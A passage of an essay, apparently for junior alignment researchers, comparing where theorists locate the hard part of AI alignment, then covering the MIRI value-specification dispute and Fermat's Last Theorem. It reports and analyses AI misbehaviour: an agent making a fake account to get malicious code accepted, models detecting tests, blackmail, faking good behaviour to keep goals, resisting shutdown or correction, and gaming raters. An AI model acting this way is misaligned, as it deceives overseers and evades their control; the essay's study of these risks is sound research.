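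A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" that August. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought "low" was probably right for catastrophic harm, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested.

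This review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it removed nothing. If the reviewers are right that the main protection will shrink as models improve, the absence of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence that trial and error is working. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limits of its case: models may change suddenly with scale, and they may notice tests more often than the company believes.

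None of this shows that iterative design must fail. Developers are finding some serious problems, but they can't yet say what share of them they find. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that nobody has a settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores may only mean that models learned during training to game the tests. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence so that other scientists can judge it. A junior theorist could use that evidence to work out how often a model that only pretends to be corrigible would pass each test.

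## Whether senior theorists agree on where the hard part lies

A theorist who spends a year learning to distinguish corrigible systems from those that only pretend to be corrigible is betting that this problem is central. Some senior theorists would agree, while others would recommend studying reward functions, how networks represent concepts, or what a mind is. These problems overlap more than their names suggest, but not completely.

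### Keeping a system aimed as it gets smarter

Soares expects some AI system to become capable far outside the conditions of its training, enough to master fields like bioengineering. He calls this the *sharp left turn*, and thinks that whatever made the system behave well until then will not carry over. The system needn't rewrite itself first, just as humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

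Humans are also his main evidence. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and those apes felt hunger and liked sex. When their descendants could reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than making reproduction their goal.

Soares imagines a company that trains its systems in video games to follow goals written in English, to let certain characters remove them from the game, and not to strip-mine the landscape. All of this works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system takes what Soares calls the "sharp left turn", when its capabilities start to generalize far beyond its training. The training that stopped it from believing convenient falsehoods still works, but the training that made it accept shutdown no longer does.

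Soares explains the difference by arguing that almost every task rewards accurate beliefs and good planning, so many kinds of training push a system towards those skills. Nothing pushes it as strongly towards the goal its developers have in mind, because a good planner can plan for any goal. Being shut down also gets in the way of most goals, so a good planner has a reason to get around the earlier training.

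In Yudkowsky's *strawberry problem*, an AI has to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing else. Copying cells takes great ability, making strawberries rather than something else shows that developers can aim the system, and stopping afterwards suggests that it is corrigible.

One commenter disputed the comparison with evolution, arguing that evolution shaped how people learn and what they find rewarding, and that their goals then came from learning. On this view, the way a child gets values is a better guide to how an AI gets them. Children often pick up something like their parents' values. Someone replied that a person's reward circuitry stays mostly the same throughout life, so children may be a poor guide to a system that its developers keep changing.

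Soares and Yudkowsky still make the claim. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which both men co-wrote, says superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. But it looks to an aggressive policy response to prevent a catastrophe, so a newcomer who takes the two men as a guide might not end up doing theory at all.

### Rewarding work that nobody can check

In 2021 Christiano saw eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as the hard part. In November 2026 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton hosted three public lectures by Christiano in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that both men think training on people's ratings is a temporary fix, because it rewards a system for getting a high score and not for really helping. The human simulator in the ELK game is a special case of this problem, since it earns its score by telling raters what they would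 believe anyway.

Christiano's example in the lectures came from UK AISI's cybersecurity tests. To get the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code, a Claude agent created a second account that posed as a user and vouched for the request. In another lecture, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said that systems can detect a test and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants.

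Paul Christiano doesn't think better graders will be enough. According to Patel's summary of his view in *Paul Christiano* (2026), they will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

Evan Hubinger (evhub), who works at Anthropic, describes much the same difficulty, which he frames as overseeing systems smarter than you. Developers can fix a fault and try again if a person can read the transcript and see what went wrong, but once the system's work is too complicated for the reader, developers have no correct answer to train towards. In November 2025 he thought this hadn't really happened yet. People wanted a model's help with some transcripts, but only because they were so long.

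Other researchers at AI labs and safety groups also place the untested part of the problem there. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic says the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, has found that basic methods of oversight work better than he expected, but thinks a lot will break down once models are far more capable than people. By these standards, the fake account is an easy case, because investigators could understand what the agent had done as soon as they found it.

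Wentworth starts with an earlier problem. Before people can check whether a system did what they wanted, they have to know what they wanted and find it among the system's concepts. He studies how systems represent abstractions and how those representations correspond to things in the world. He wants results that people can test on many existing systems, and theorems showing that those results also hold for new kinds of systems. A tool that finds the concept "diamond" in today's networks would be of little use if it stopped working when developers changed the design or when the system began to represent carbon differently.

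### Three ways to train in a bad goal

Hubinger treats oversight and goals as separate problems. In early 2024 he listed three ways in which training could give a model bad goals, with his probability that each would be catastrophic:

- 5–10% for bad goals that appear just from training a large enough model to predict text
- 10–15% for reinforcement learning (training by reward) that accidentally brings out a bad character from the many that a text predictor can imitate
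- 20–25% for a lot of reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company.

By November 2025 he had cut his estimate for the first danger, the one that had worried him least, to 1–5%, because text predictors had kept behaving like predictors as they grew. He gave no new figures for the other two. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one is catastrophic would have fallen only from 32–43% to 29–39%.

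The bad characters that models have adopted so far were easy to spot. They tended to write down their intentions, and some resorted to blackmail, like villains in fiction about AI. evhub suggests this may be because a weak model is bad at imitating a clever schemer, so training doesn't select for one. A stronger model could imitate one better, and training might then select for the schemer.

Hubinger worries most about training AI on long tasks. Suppose a company trains an AI chief executive by rewarding profit over several years. Gaining money and influence and staying in charge would all help it earn that reward. Enough training of this kind could produce an agent with long-term goals of its own, which would behave well in training so that nobody changed them. Rewarding good results would then no longer correct the goals, and they could drift in any direction. In 2025, Hubinger thought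 developers had done little of this training but were clearly moving towards it.

### Getting a system to care

*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* begins with a hypothetical solution, which is to scan a person's brain and run the copy on a computer that can pause the world whenever the copy needs time to think. The machine would share that person's preferences because it would more or less be that person. But brain scanning is decades behind AI, so a machine will have to learn what the scan would have copied.

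Teaching a system what a person wants is harder than training a cat detector, which engineers do without difficulty even though nobody can write a formula for a cat. No single scene shows everything a person wants the way one photograph can show a cat, so the learner has to act in many different situations and see what happens. It may therefore need to be competent before it can learn to care about the person at all, and by then it can interfere with attempts to correct it. For instance, if developers tell it to serve whoever is typing at a certain terminal, it might take over the terminal.

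The post's author, who works on agent foundations, connects this to known results about reinforcement learning. In some environments, a learner that explores enough to be sure of finding the best policy must make catastrophic mistakes. People mostly avoid such traps because pain and disgust deter them. An AI would have no comparable deterrent against disabling the people who correct it, since that isn't a trap from its point of view.

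Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that works like a brain, thinks the hard part is writing the reward function, the code that decides what a learner finds rewarding. He doesn't think this code has to spell out human values in full, because people learn most of the details during their lives, and the parts of the brain's reward system that matter here don't seem very complicated to him. But he rules out rewards based only on how behaviour looks, because punishing a system when you catch it lying also teaches it not to get caught.

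A reader objected that judging work is often easier than doing it, and that learned spam filters work well. Byrnes answered that people built those filters by watching them fail and fixing them. Nobody can watch how an AI would use a chance to copy itself onto the internet if it has never had that chance. Byrnes thinks developers should stage such chances, but only as a check.

tsvibt's answer is the hardest to turn into a project. He thinks minds are so large, interdependent and strange that people lack the concepts to discuss them, so he wants beginners to ask what a concept is, or how truth and goodness work. Someone who decides that a chess program is too simple to teach them about minds should consider whether the same is true of everything else that isn't much like a mind.

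| Theorist or post | The hard part | What a junior theorist might work on |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and Yudkowsky | Keeping a system on any chosen goal through a sharp left turn | Conditions under which a goal survives a large gain in ability |
| Christiano | Training rewards answers that score well, whether or not they are true or helpful | Explaining a network's behaviour well enough to detect such answers |
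| Wentworth | Knowing what we want and finding it in a system's concepts | Theorems about which concepts different systems will share |
| Hubinger | Overseeing smarter systems, and goals learned from long tasks | Oversight that needs no correct answers; predicting how training generalises |
| *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* | A learner becomes able to resist correction before it cares | Whether any feedback can do fundamentally better than reward |
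| Byrnes | Writing a reward function that doesn't teach concealment | Rewards that depend on more than outward behaviour |
| tsvibt | The size and strangeness of minds | Breaking whole plans and questioning basic concepts |

### Different names for one difficulty

You can compare two of these claims by imagining that somebody has solved one of them and seeing how much of the other remains.

If somebody solved ELK, developers could ask a system whether the diamond is still in the vault and rely on the answer. That would remove a good deal of Hubinger's oversight problem, because a person who can't follow the system's work could ask about its results. It would also help with Byrnes's worry about concealed lies, and with graders that reward whatever looks good. These three theorists are describing much the same difficulty, and a junior theorist could move between their projects without starting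 again.

Even with honest answers about the diamond, Wentworth would still not know what people want, and a system could still resist shutdown. Several theorists describe this resistance in different words. Soares expects a capable planner to get around its shutdown training, Hubinger expects an agent to fake good behaviour to protect its goals, and the learner in the "hard core" post interferes with its own correction. A method that made systems indifferent to having their goals changed would help with all three.

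Even so, that post's claim of a single hard core is too strong, because this grouping still leaves at least two difficulties, and solving one wouldn't solve the other.

### Different pictures of how powerful AI will arrive

Some of the disagreement is about engineering. Soares expects a system to gain many of its abilities outside of training, much as people gain many of theirs from culture and textbooks rather than from their genes. In that case, training could shape the system's goals in small steps and still miss the period when the system becomes dangerous.

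Byrnes thinks Soares and Yudkowsky compare training to evolution. On that view, the trained system learns by itself, as a person does during a lifetime, and might think for the equivalent of decades between training steps. A sharp left turn could easily happen in that gap. Byrnes instead expects the code that developers write to resemble a person's learning within a lifetime. The reward function would then keep operating while the system learned, which helps explain why he puts so much weight on getting it right.

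Soares had also written an imaginary dialogue with Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, two researchers whose plans he thought avoided the problem. Both replied, and one gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. The other agreed that his plans didn't deal with a sharp left turn. He explained that he thought one unlikely, so he was trying to solve alignment in the futures he did expect. This isn't flinching from the problem, and he said he would care a lot about evidence that he was wrong.

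People who expect smooth progress can end up very optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. According to Transformer, he thinks no new model will leap far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage, so developers can fail many times and learn from their failures. If he is right, much of the hard part does not need to be solved.

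A junior theorist can do something about this kind of disagreement, which depends partly on how much of a system's ability comes from training and how much it picks up while working. Researchers can measure this in current systems, and the results would address the right question, though they might change with the next design.

### Where they really conflict

Soares and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) agree on what ELK would achieve but disagree on how important it is. Someone from ARC told Soares that ELK was never meant to handle the sharp left turn. ARC wanted an ingredient for outer alignment, and would accept not understanding most of an AI's thinking if the AI honestly answered a narrow set of questions about an action's consequences. Soares thinks this leaves out the main problem.

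Theorists also disagree about how much looking inside networks will help. Hubinger puts interpretability near the top of his list because a cleverer model can pretend better in a test but isn't obviously better at *not thinking* about pretending. The "hard core" post is less hopeful, because a competent system with bad goals benefits from being unreadable and may work that out for itself. tsvibt raises a broader doubt in an example of how to generalise from a failed idea, where he suggests considering whether every indirect way of accessing a mind takes a lot of effort and reveals little of what matters.

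Researchers also disagree about how much to rely on AI research assistants, which matters even more to someone choosing a career. Patel describes the plan Christiano discusses as hoping that AI systems will find the solution themselves during a period of rapid AI progress. Byrnes thinks nobody should expect language models to write the reward function. Hubinger wants to automate alignment research but thinks people still need to work on the hard parts now. Aligning an automated researcher might require solving some of them, and a race between developers could leave the automated researcher too little time to finish.

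The order in which Soares would tackle the problems is also in doubt. He thinks getting an AI to fill the universe with diamonds is easier than getting it to do good, so anyone with a plan for the second should be able to do the first. A commenter pointed out that this might be false, because the way to keep a goal stable could depend on the goal. A method that works by learning what people value might be able to produce a diamond-making AI only by going through the whole process with a different target. Work that Soares regards as a side issue would then be part of the solution.

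### Whether the hard bit is clear enough to discuss

In his reply to Soares's criticism of ELK, Christiano complained that Soares relied on a rough intuition about where the hard part was. Christiano preferred to find the hardest problems he could describe concretely and work on those.

Wentworth objected that finding a faithful, concrete statement of the problem might itself be the hard part, in which case someone who works only on concrete problems would always miss it.

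Christiano answered that a difficulty could be concrete without being formalised. He wanted to be able to discuss examples where the difficulty makes particular approaches fail, and to predict where it will appear when you break the problem into pieces. If it appeared elsewhere, you would have to change your mind. He could accept the sharp left turn if people had examined many plausible approaches, seen each one fail, and introduced the term for what the failures had in common, but he didn't yet see it that way.

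By this standard, Soares does better than Christiano acknowledged, but not well enough. His story about the video-game company is concrete, and he said when he expected ELK to fail. But he doesn't give a worked case in which a specified system gains a specified ability and a specified training method stops working. The ELK report has many cases like that, and readers can argue with them line by line.

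Soares recognises a related weakness. He expects little new warning before the sharp left turn, so people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late. He writes that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could AI that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he can't name those levels in advance.

Wentworth's objection still has some merit, because important problems do begin as vague ones. But another commenter noted that a theorist who follows his view could spend any amount of time looking for a precise version of a problem that doesn't exist. A junior theorist who wants to work on the sharp left turn should therefore probably start by trying to build the missing case. Several honest but failed attempts would be some evidence against the claim.

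### What happens when researchers score the same proposals

Nobody has measured how far theorists agree about the hard part. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It describes a test in which an AI model has to pick, from each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals, the one that an experienced researcher preferred. Other researchers would match that choice an estimated 77% of the time.

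Baig and colleagues had a Claude model write 135 proposals and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores.

Before any discussion, the researchers' preferences between proposals matched those of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. After discussion, they matched 49% of the time. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that the researcher reported holding with strong confidence, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons.

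Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. The 77% therefore describes fairly clear cases, and mentors will probably agree less often when a newcomer is choosing between two decent projects. As a rough guide, researchers would agree 77% of the time if they reliably saw the same winner in 54% of cases and guessed in the rest. They would agree 53% of the time if they saw the same winner in only 6% of cases.

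The 77% is uncertain. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues took a score for each from the other discussion pair and compared the two. They think this slightly underestimates agreement because people use the scale differently. They found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both. With so few pairs, and some proposals appearing in up to ten of them, either figure could easily be off by ten points.

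The recorded discussions are more useful for judging whether theorists agree on the hard part. About 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI would behave. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal. Theorists disagree about the sharp left turn because they have different expectations about the facts, and about ELK's importance because they weigh those criteria differently. The test at least shows that both kinds of disagreement also arise when people judge small, well-defined projects.

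The study can't show who is right about the hard part, because it measures agreement, not whether a project turned out to help. All ten researchers did empirical work and came through MATS or Constellation, a research centre, so some of their agreement may come from a shared framing. The human-written projects that inspired the proposals were four-month experiments for one or two people, on topics like controlling and supervising models. A researcher could prefer the better experiment in every pair and still agree with Soares that none of them addressed the real problem.

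## The value-specification dispute as a test of an earlier claim

Researchers can agree about the hard part and all be wrong, so it would help to check how an old claim about it turned out. The closest case is a dispute about what MIRI's researchers wrote between 2007 and 2017. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant, even when their wording was loose. Some people remembered MIRI warning that this would be very hard. MIRI's researchers replied that they had always placed the main difficulty elsewhere.

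The dispute involves three claims that are easy to confuse:

- *understanding*: an AI will have an accurate picture of what people value
- *value specification*: people can produce a usable function or procedure that says how good an outcome is by human lights
- *caring*: an AI will act on those values.

A con artist may understand a victim's values very well without caring about them or describing them honestly to anyone who asks.

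### What MIRI's researchers wrote

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until the outcome you specified happens. Your mother is inside a burning building. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so you show it her photograph and ask for her to end up as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish smaller than "an entire human morality" is safe.

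The pump has no mind, so the story can't show that an AI would misunderstand people. It shows how much a wish has to include, a question of value specification. But Yudkowsky also wrote that a safe genie must share the values behind the wish, which concerns what the genie cares about. In May 2024 he added a note complaining that people were citing the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble predicting human values. His point was that human values are complicated, which matters because an AI would have to be made to want something that complicated.

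Yudkowsky, in *AI Alignment*, a talk at Stanford in May 2016, used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse has a broom fill a cauldron and it won't stop pouring. He wrote the broom's goal as a function:

U = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

Mickey would also subtract, say, 10 points for a flooded workshop and at least 1,000 for a death, but the function leaves these out. It also gives the broom no reason to stop, because another bucket always makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full. The broom does what the function rewards, so the mistake is in the function. In the abstract for the talk, *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), Yudkowsky asked whether someone who could formally specify a powerful agent's preferences could get it to move one strawberry onto a plate safely. He expected difficulty even if the agent had whatever preferences that person wrote down.

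Another story in the same talk supports the opposite reading. Programmers build an AI to make people smile, and when it proposes injecting people with heroin, they add a penalty for giving drugs. A smarter version plans to make people's brains produce opiates instead. By then it can tell that the programmers would object, so it keeps its behaviour reassuring, and they are delighted by how many new moral problems it gets right. Yudkowsky didn't present this as the most likely outcome, but it shows that in 2016 he was already imagining an AI that gives good moral answers without caring about them. That October, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, he described the difficulty as "pointing" an agent at intended values or simple tasks, which could refer to specifying values, getting the agent to care about them, or both.

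Soares's wording changed too. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced his paper *The Value Learning Problem* with an abstract that put the fault in the specification, since a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed" but the program may fit people's intentions poorly. In a later version of the abstract, even a machine that understands its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". Soares quoted the later wording in 2023 as evidence that he had been writing about caring all along. The earlier wording supports that claim less well, though he had already warned in the 2015 paper that builders must make a system pursue human intentions as well as understand them.

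In a 2017 talk at Google, Soares retold the story of the broom and called it pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. He said most of the critical work was in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the result to the part of the system that chooses actions, and he was clearly worried about both.

MIRI's research agendas gave value specification a prominent place. Taylor et al. (2016) named two major technical obstacles: specifying the right kind of objective function, and avoiding harm when the objective doesn't quite match what the designers intended. Neither is obviously about getting a system to care about an objective that its designers have already specified correctly. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, also lists "Value Specification" as one of three groups of open problems, though it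 gives that group only about two of the eight pages on those problems.

Some sympathetic readers described the difficulty as getting an AI to understand human values. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) charitably interpreted a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm that MIRI's critics had singled out. On this reading, human values are hard for an AI to understand because complicated concepts in general are. Yudkowsky's contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) is closer to what he says now, since he argued there that cognitive power alone doesn't give a machine the goals people want.

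### Barnett's argument

In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should change their minds about part of the problem. His argument has five steps:

1. MIRI's researchers presented value specification as a serious difficulty, in addition to the difficulty of getting an AI to care.
2. Solving it means having a function that people can actually consult. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent.
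3. GPT-4 distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and it tells people its answers.
4. People will soon be able to ask a successor about outcomes of many kinds and use its answers as the function.
5. Value specification is therefore easier than MIRI's researchers suggested, and they should think alignment somewhat easier than they did.

Barnett did not claim that MIRI had expected AIs to lack an understanding of human values, that GPT-4 cares about those values, or that anyone had solved inner alignment, which he thought was probably the hard part.

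His best evidence includes a 2017 reference page that he attributes to Yudkowsky. It describes an ideal function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the universe's true value, and suggests that having this function would probably solve "the whole problem". That phrase could mean all of alignment or only the problem of identifying values. Either way, the page treats the function as something nobody knew how to get.

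Barnett guessed that MIRI's researchers had expected AIs to learn language only shortly before becoming extremely powerful, too late for people to make use of it. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitted that neither of them had predicted language ability like GPT-4's so early.

### The replies

Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He considers prediction straightforward in theory but shaping an AI's preferences hard. The complexity of human values makes this harder still, because the preferences have to include more. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if you could build the machine but are no reason to think you can. Barnett complained that Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI had all answered a claim he had explicitly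 rejected.

Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one by one. He said that in 2014 MIRI had reluctantly chosen "value specification" as a name for the part of alignment that would remain once someone could make an AI reliably maximise diamonds. He considered this part "smallish but nontrivial", and suspected that MIRI's use of the term had been needlessly confusing. He also asked what people gain from GPT-4's judgement when an AI could already ask a human.

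One reply is that a model is far faster and can take in much more of the AI's situation, but speed alone doesn't make the AI care about the answer. In another exchange, someone pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a very short instruction for finding out what is good, and nobody thinks it solves alignment.

A defender of MIRI's view argued, as Soares does, that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. Suppose an AI wants to calculate digits of pi, but realises that its programmers will leave it alone if it makes diamonds. It will make diamonds in training just as well as an AI that wants diamonds. A critic replied that developers choose what training rewards, and could devote half of the training to good conduct. That would correct bad conduct the developers can see, but the AI that wants digits of pi doesn't show any.

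Another commenter put this in terms of description length. Training tends to find the simplest goal that fits the data. A better model of the world makes human values simpler to describe, but it also makes other goals simpler. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose each extra bit of description halves the chance that training finds a goal. If human values take 1,000 bits and a bad goal that behaves well in training takes 990, the bad goal is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely. If a better model of the world cuts these to 100 and 90 bits, the gap is still 10 bits, so the odds are the same. The commenter didn't know which goal is simpler, so the argument limits what we can conclude from GPT-4's understanding of human values, but it doesn't prove that making an AI care about them is hard.

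### Values that can survive optimisation

Soares also disputed how much value specification GPT-4 had achieved. He estimated that picking something worth optimising for is under 20% of the alignment problem, and said that ordinary moral judgement is not the hard part even of that task. An AI that knows what to do when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre hasn't found a goal that stays good when a powerful system pursues it as hard as it can.

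An example from Yudkowsky's Stanford talk shows the difference. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding an AI for finding shorter descriptions of what it observes, because science and art do this. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could earn more reward by building a machine that encrypts long strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the key, which would give strings that had looked random a very short description. The proposal sounds reasonable for the actions people think of, but fails on the one that scores highest. The talk predates GPT-4, so the argument about optimisation does too, even though Soares cited some of Yudkowsky's other statements of it only from memory.

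*What is ambitious value learning?*, written years before GPT-4, sets a similar standard. The aim of ambitious value learning is to learn a function that an AI could pursue to make the world better for people than they could make it themselves, so matching human judgement would not be enough.

A commenter who had read the whole argument thought the two sides defined "human values" differently. Barnett means what you learn by asking people what they value and what they would do. MIRI means something closer to what people would conclude after thinking for much longer and with new ideas, which Yudkowsky calls *coherent extrapolated volition*. GPT-4 can report the first, but the commenter thought working out the second would be about as hard as making new scientific discoveries.

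Barnett accepted that Yudkowsky's ultimate aim was that ambitious, but pointed out that Yudkowsky had advised people to begin with an AI that does one limited task. An AI built to cure cancer, for example, would need to know what counts as curing cancer without killing the patients, but not everything that humanity might one day value. Yudkowsky had thought even this would be difficult, and Barnett thought GPT-4 was substantial progress on it. Distinguishing the two definitions therefore doesn't refute Barnett's argument, because Yudkowsky's advice for a first system never required the more demanding one.

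Wentworth thought MIRI's objection also applied to limited aims. People's answers to questions about good outcomes are not the same as good outcomes, so an AI that pursues favourable answers hard enough will find cases where the two differ. Soares proposed pointing the AI at the conclusions careful people would reach, without trying to write those conclusions down. He warned against pointing it at a model's imitation of people, because small errors in how the model reasons could grow into large ones.

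Barnett did suggest using a language model's judgements to train a more capable agent, and he thought the general strategy would probably work to his satisfaction if somebody solved inner alignment and some other problems. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thought "inner alignment" might then mean nearly the whole problem. If an agent whose only goal is high scores finds a passage of text that makes the model give a top score to something terrible, it will use that passage.

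### What people have said since

A year later Barnett stood by his argument but regretted his careless wording. When LessWrong reviewed its 2023 posts, around the start of 2025, one reviewer called Barnett's post extremely important but said the discussion had essentially failed to make progress. Another reader accepted that the problem of extracting rough human values now looked solvable, but counted this as about half of one of the 43 points in *AGI Ruin* and thought any of the rest could still kill everyone.

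Soares and Yudkowsky kept their emphasis on goals in *The Problem* (2025). The older picture, in which the danger is a gap between what people ask for and what they mean, still appears in Schneier's *AIs as Modern Genies*. Schneier compares AI to the genies of folklore, who grant a wish exactly as worded.

Anthropic's 2026 experiments with Claude Mythos 5 are better evidence about caring than anything available to Barnett, because the model could say that its attack might do harm but usually continued. However, it may have convinced itself that the attack was acceptable, and one model's failure doesn't show that caring is hard to produce in general.

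### What the dispute tested

| Claim | What MIRI's researchers expected | What language models have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A superintelligence would have it | Much weaker systems have a good deal of it |
| Value specification | Difficult, with no agreed standard for success | Usable answers in ordinary cases, but not a function known to be safe to optimise |
| Caring | It would not come automatically | Mostly good behaviour, with some serious failures and no agreed test of motives |

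The claim that a superintelligence wouldn't understand us would have been a clear prediction, but attributing it to MIRI is a misreading. The claims that "human values are complex" and that "extracting preferences would be no easy task" are too vague to be proven wrong. For example, someone could defend the second by pointing out that GPT-4 took years of research and an enormous amount of computing power.

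The closest thing to a prediction was about timing. Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. GPT-4 understood many English sentences but came nowhere near controlling the Earth. A commenter argued that the remark could still prove right, because it meant only that control would follow language understanding within a few decades. Bensinger added that expecting language ability to arrive late is different from thinking it would solve much of alignment.

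MIRI's critics were partly misreading it, but its emphasis also changed. In 2016 a reader of Taylor and colleagues' agenda could reasonably have concluded that specifying objectives was about half the problem. By 2023 Soares was calling it less than a fifth. He offered the innocent explanation that he used the fragility of human values to introduce the subject because newcomers find it the easiest difficulty to grasp. That is probably true, but it should worry anyone who teaches, because students may assume that the difficulty they learn first is the most important.

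A small part of the problem can still matter a great deal. Suppose survival requires both value specification and caring, and someone put the chances of achieving them at 50% and 10%, or 5% together. If GPT-4 led that person to raise the first figure to 90%, the combined chance would rise to 9%, nearly double. But someone who had already put value specification at 90% would have little reason to change their estimate. MIRI's early texts don't include figures like these, so nobody can work out how much its researchers should have changed their estimates. I think Barnett was right that they should have changed them a little.

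 They had less reason to conclude that alignment as a whole was easy, which he never asked them to do.

### Stating a claim so that it can fail

Some people in the dispute said what would change their minds. Vojta Kovarik, who thinks the real problem is getting powerful AIs to care *robustly*, said it would help if developers could make language models that nobody can trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate input and output filters. Soares predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1990 wouldn't come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition when asked what superintelligent machines should do. A team could run that test, though Soares warned that it bears only loosely on the ability he cares about.

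A mentor who makes a claim about the hard part today could follow their example. The claim "everyday moral judgement isn't safe to optimise" becomes testable if the mentor names a system, a measurement and a disappointing result. A junior theorist could have a language model score plans in a simulated town where the researchers know every side effect. The theorist would pick the highest-scoring plan out of 10, then 1,000, then 100,000, and check how good each chosen plan really is.

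If the mentor is right, the real quality of the chosen plan should eventually fall as the search widens, even though its score keeps rising. The mentor should also predict in advance how better models will do. If each new generation allows a search 100 times as wide before quality falls, the problem may be shrinking faster than the danger grows. If quality falls at about the same search width in every generation, the claim looks much stronger.

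The mentor also has to say which systems the claim covers. One of MIRI's defenders argued that GPT-4 was weak evidence because the hard problems begin at human level. Another commenter thought GPT-4 was already above people in some ways and below them in others, so "human level" doesn't mark when the test begins. Naming an ability would be clearer, such as making plans whose flaws an expert can't find in a week.

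Some claims concern only systems far more advanced than today's, and a mentor may be unable to name any result from current models that would count against them. The mentor should tell the mentee this before the mentee chooses a project, because two years of experiments might persuade everyone else without changing the mentor's mind.

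## Whether hard problems have been solved head-on or indirectly

Experiments may never settle where the hard part of alignment lies, so people also argue from history. A common claim is that great problems are often solved by someone who was working on something else. If so, a newcomer may lose little by starting on a side problem. Mathematics is a good place to test the claim, because its famous problems have precise statements and we usually know who solved them and how.

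### Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For three centuries most people who tried to prove this worked on one exponent, or one family of exponents, at a time. By 1993 they had proved it for every exponent up to four million, but infinitely many remained.

In the 1950s Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura began to suspect a connection between elliptic curves and modular forms. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − x, and a modular form is a function with an unusual amount of symmetry. The two mathematicians came to believe that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is "modular", meaning that it matches a modular form. Nobody at the time thought this was related to Fermat's Last Theorem.

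Then, in the mid-1980s, Gerhard Frey imagined that Fermat was wrong. He took a supposed solution with prime exponent p and used it to write down an elliptic curve:

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

Frey argued that this curve would be too strange to be modular. Jean-Pierre Serre identified the gap in the argument, and Ken Ribet filled it in 1986 by showing that if the curve were modular, a modular form of a very simple type would have to exist. Mathematicians already knew that there are none of that type. So proving that curves like Frey's are always modular would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

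Andrew Wiles had wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem since he was ten, but as a student he put it aside to work on elliptic curves. When he heard about Ribet's result, he dropped most of his other research, as Hamming said great scientists do when they find a clue. He worked on modularity for seven years, mostly in secret, and announced a proof in 1993. The next year, he and Richard Taylor repaired a serious gap in it.

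The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem supports both the direct and the indirect approach. Taniyama and Shimura were working on something else, and Wiles learned his tools while working on other problems. But from 1986, Wiles worked on the one step he knew would be enough to prove the theorem.

### The rising sea and the pinched neck

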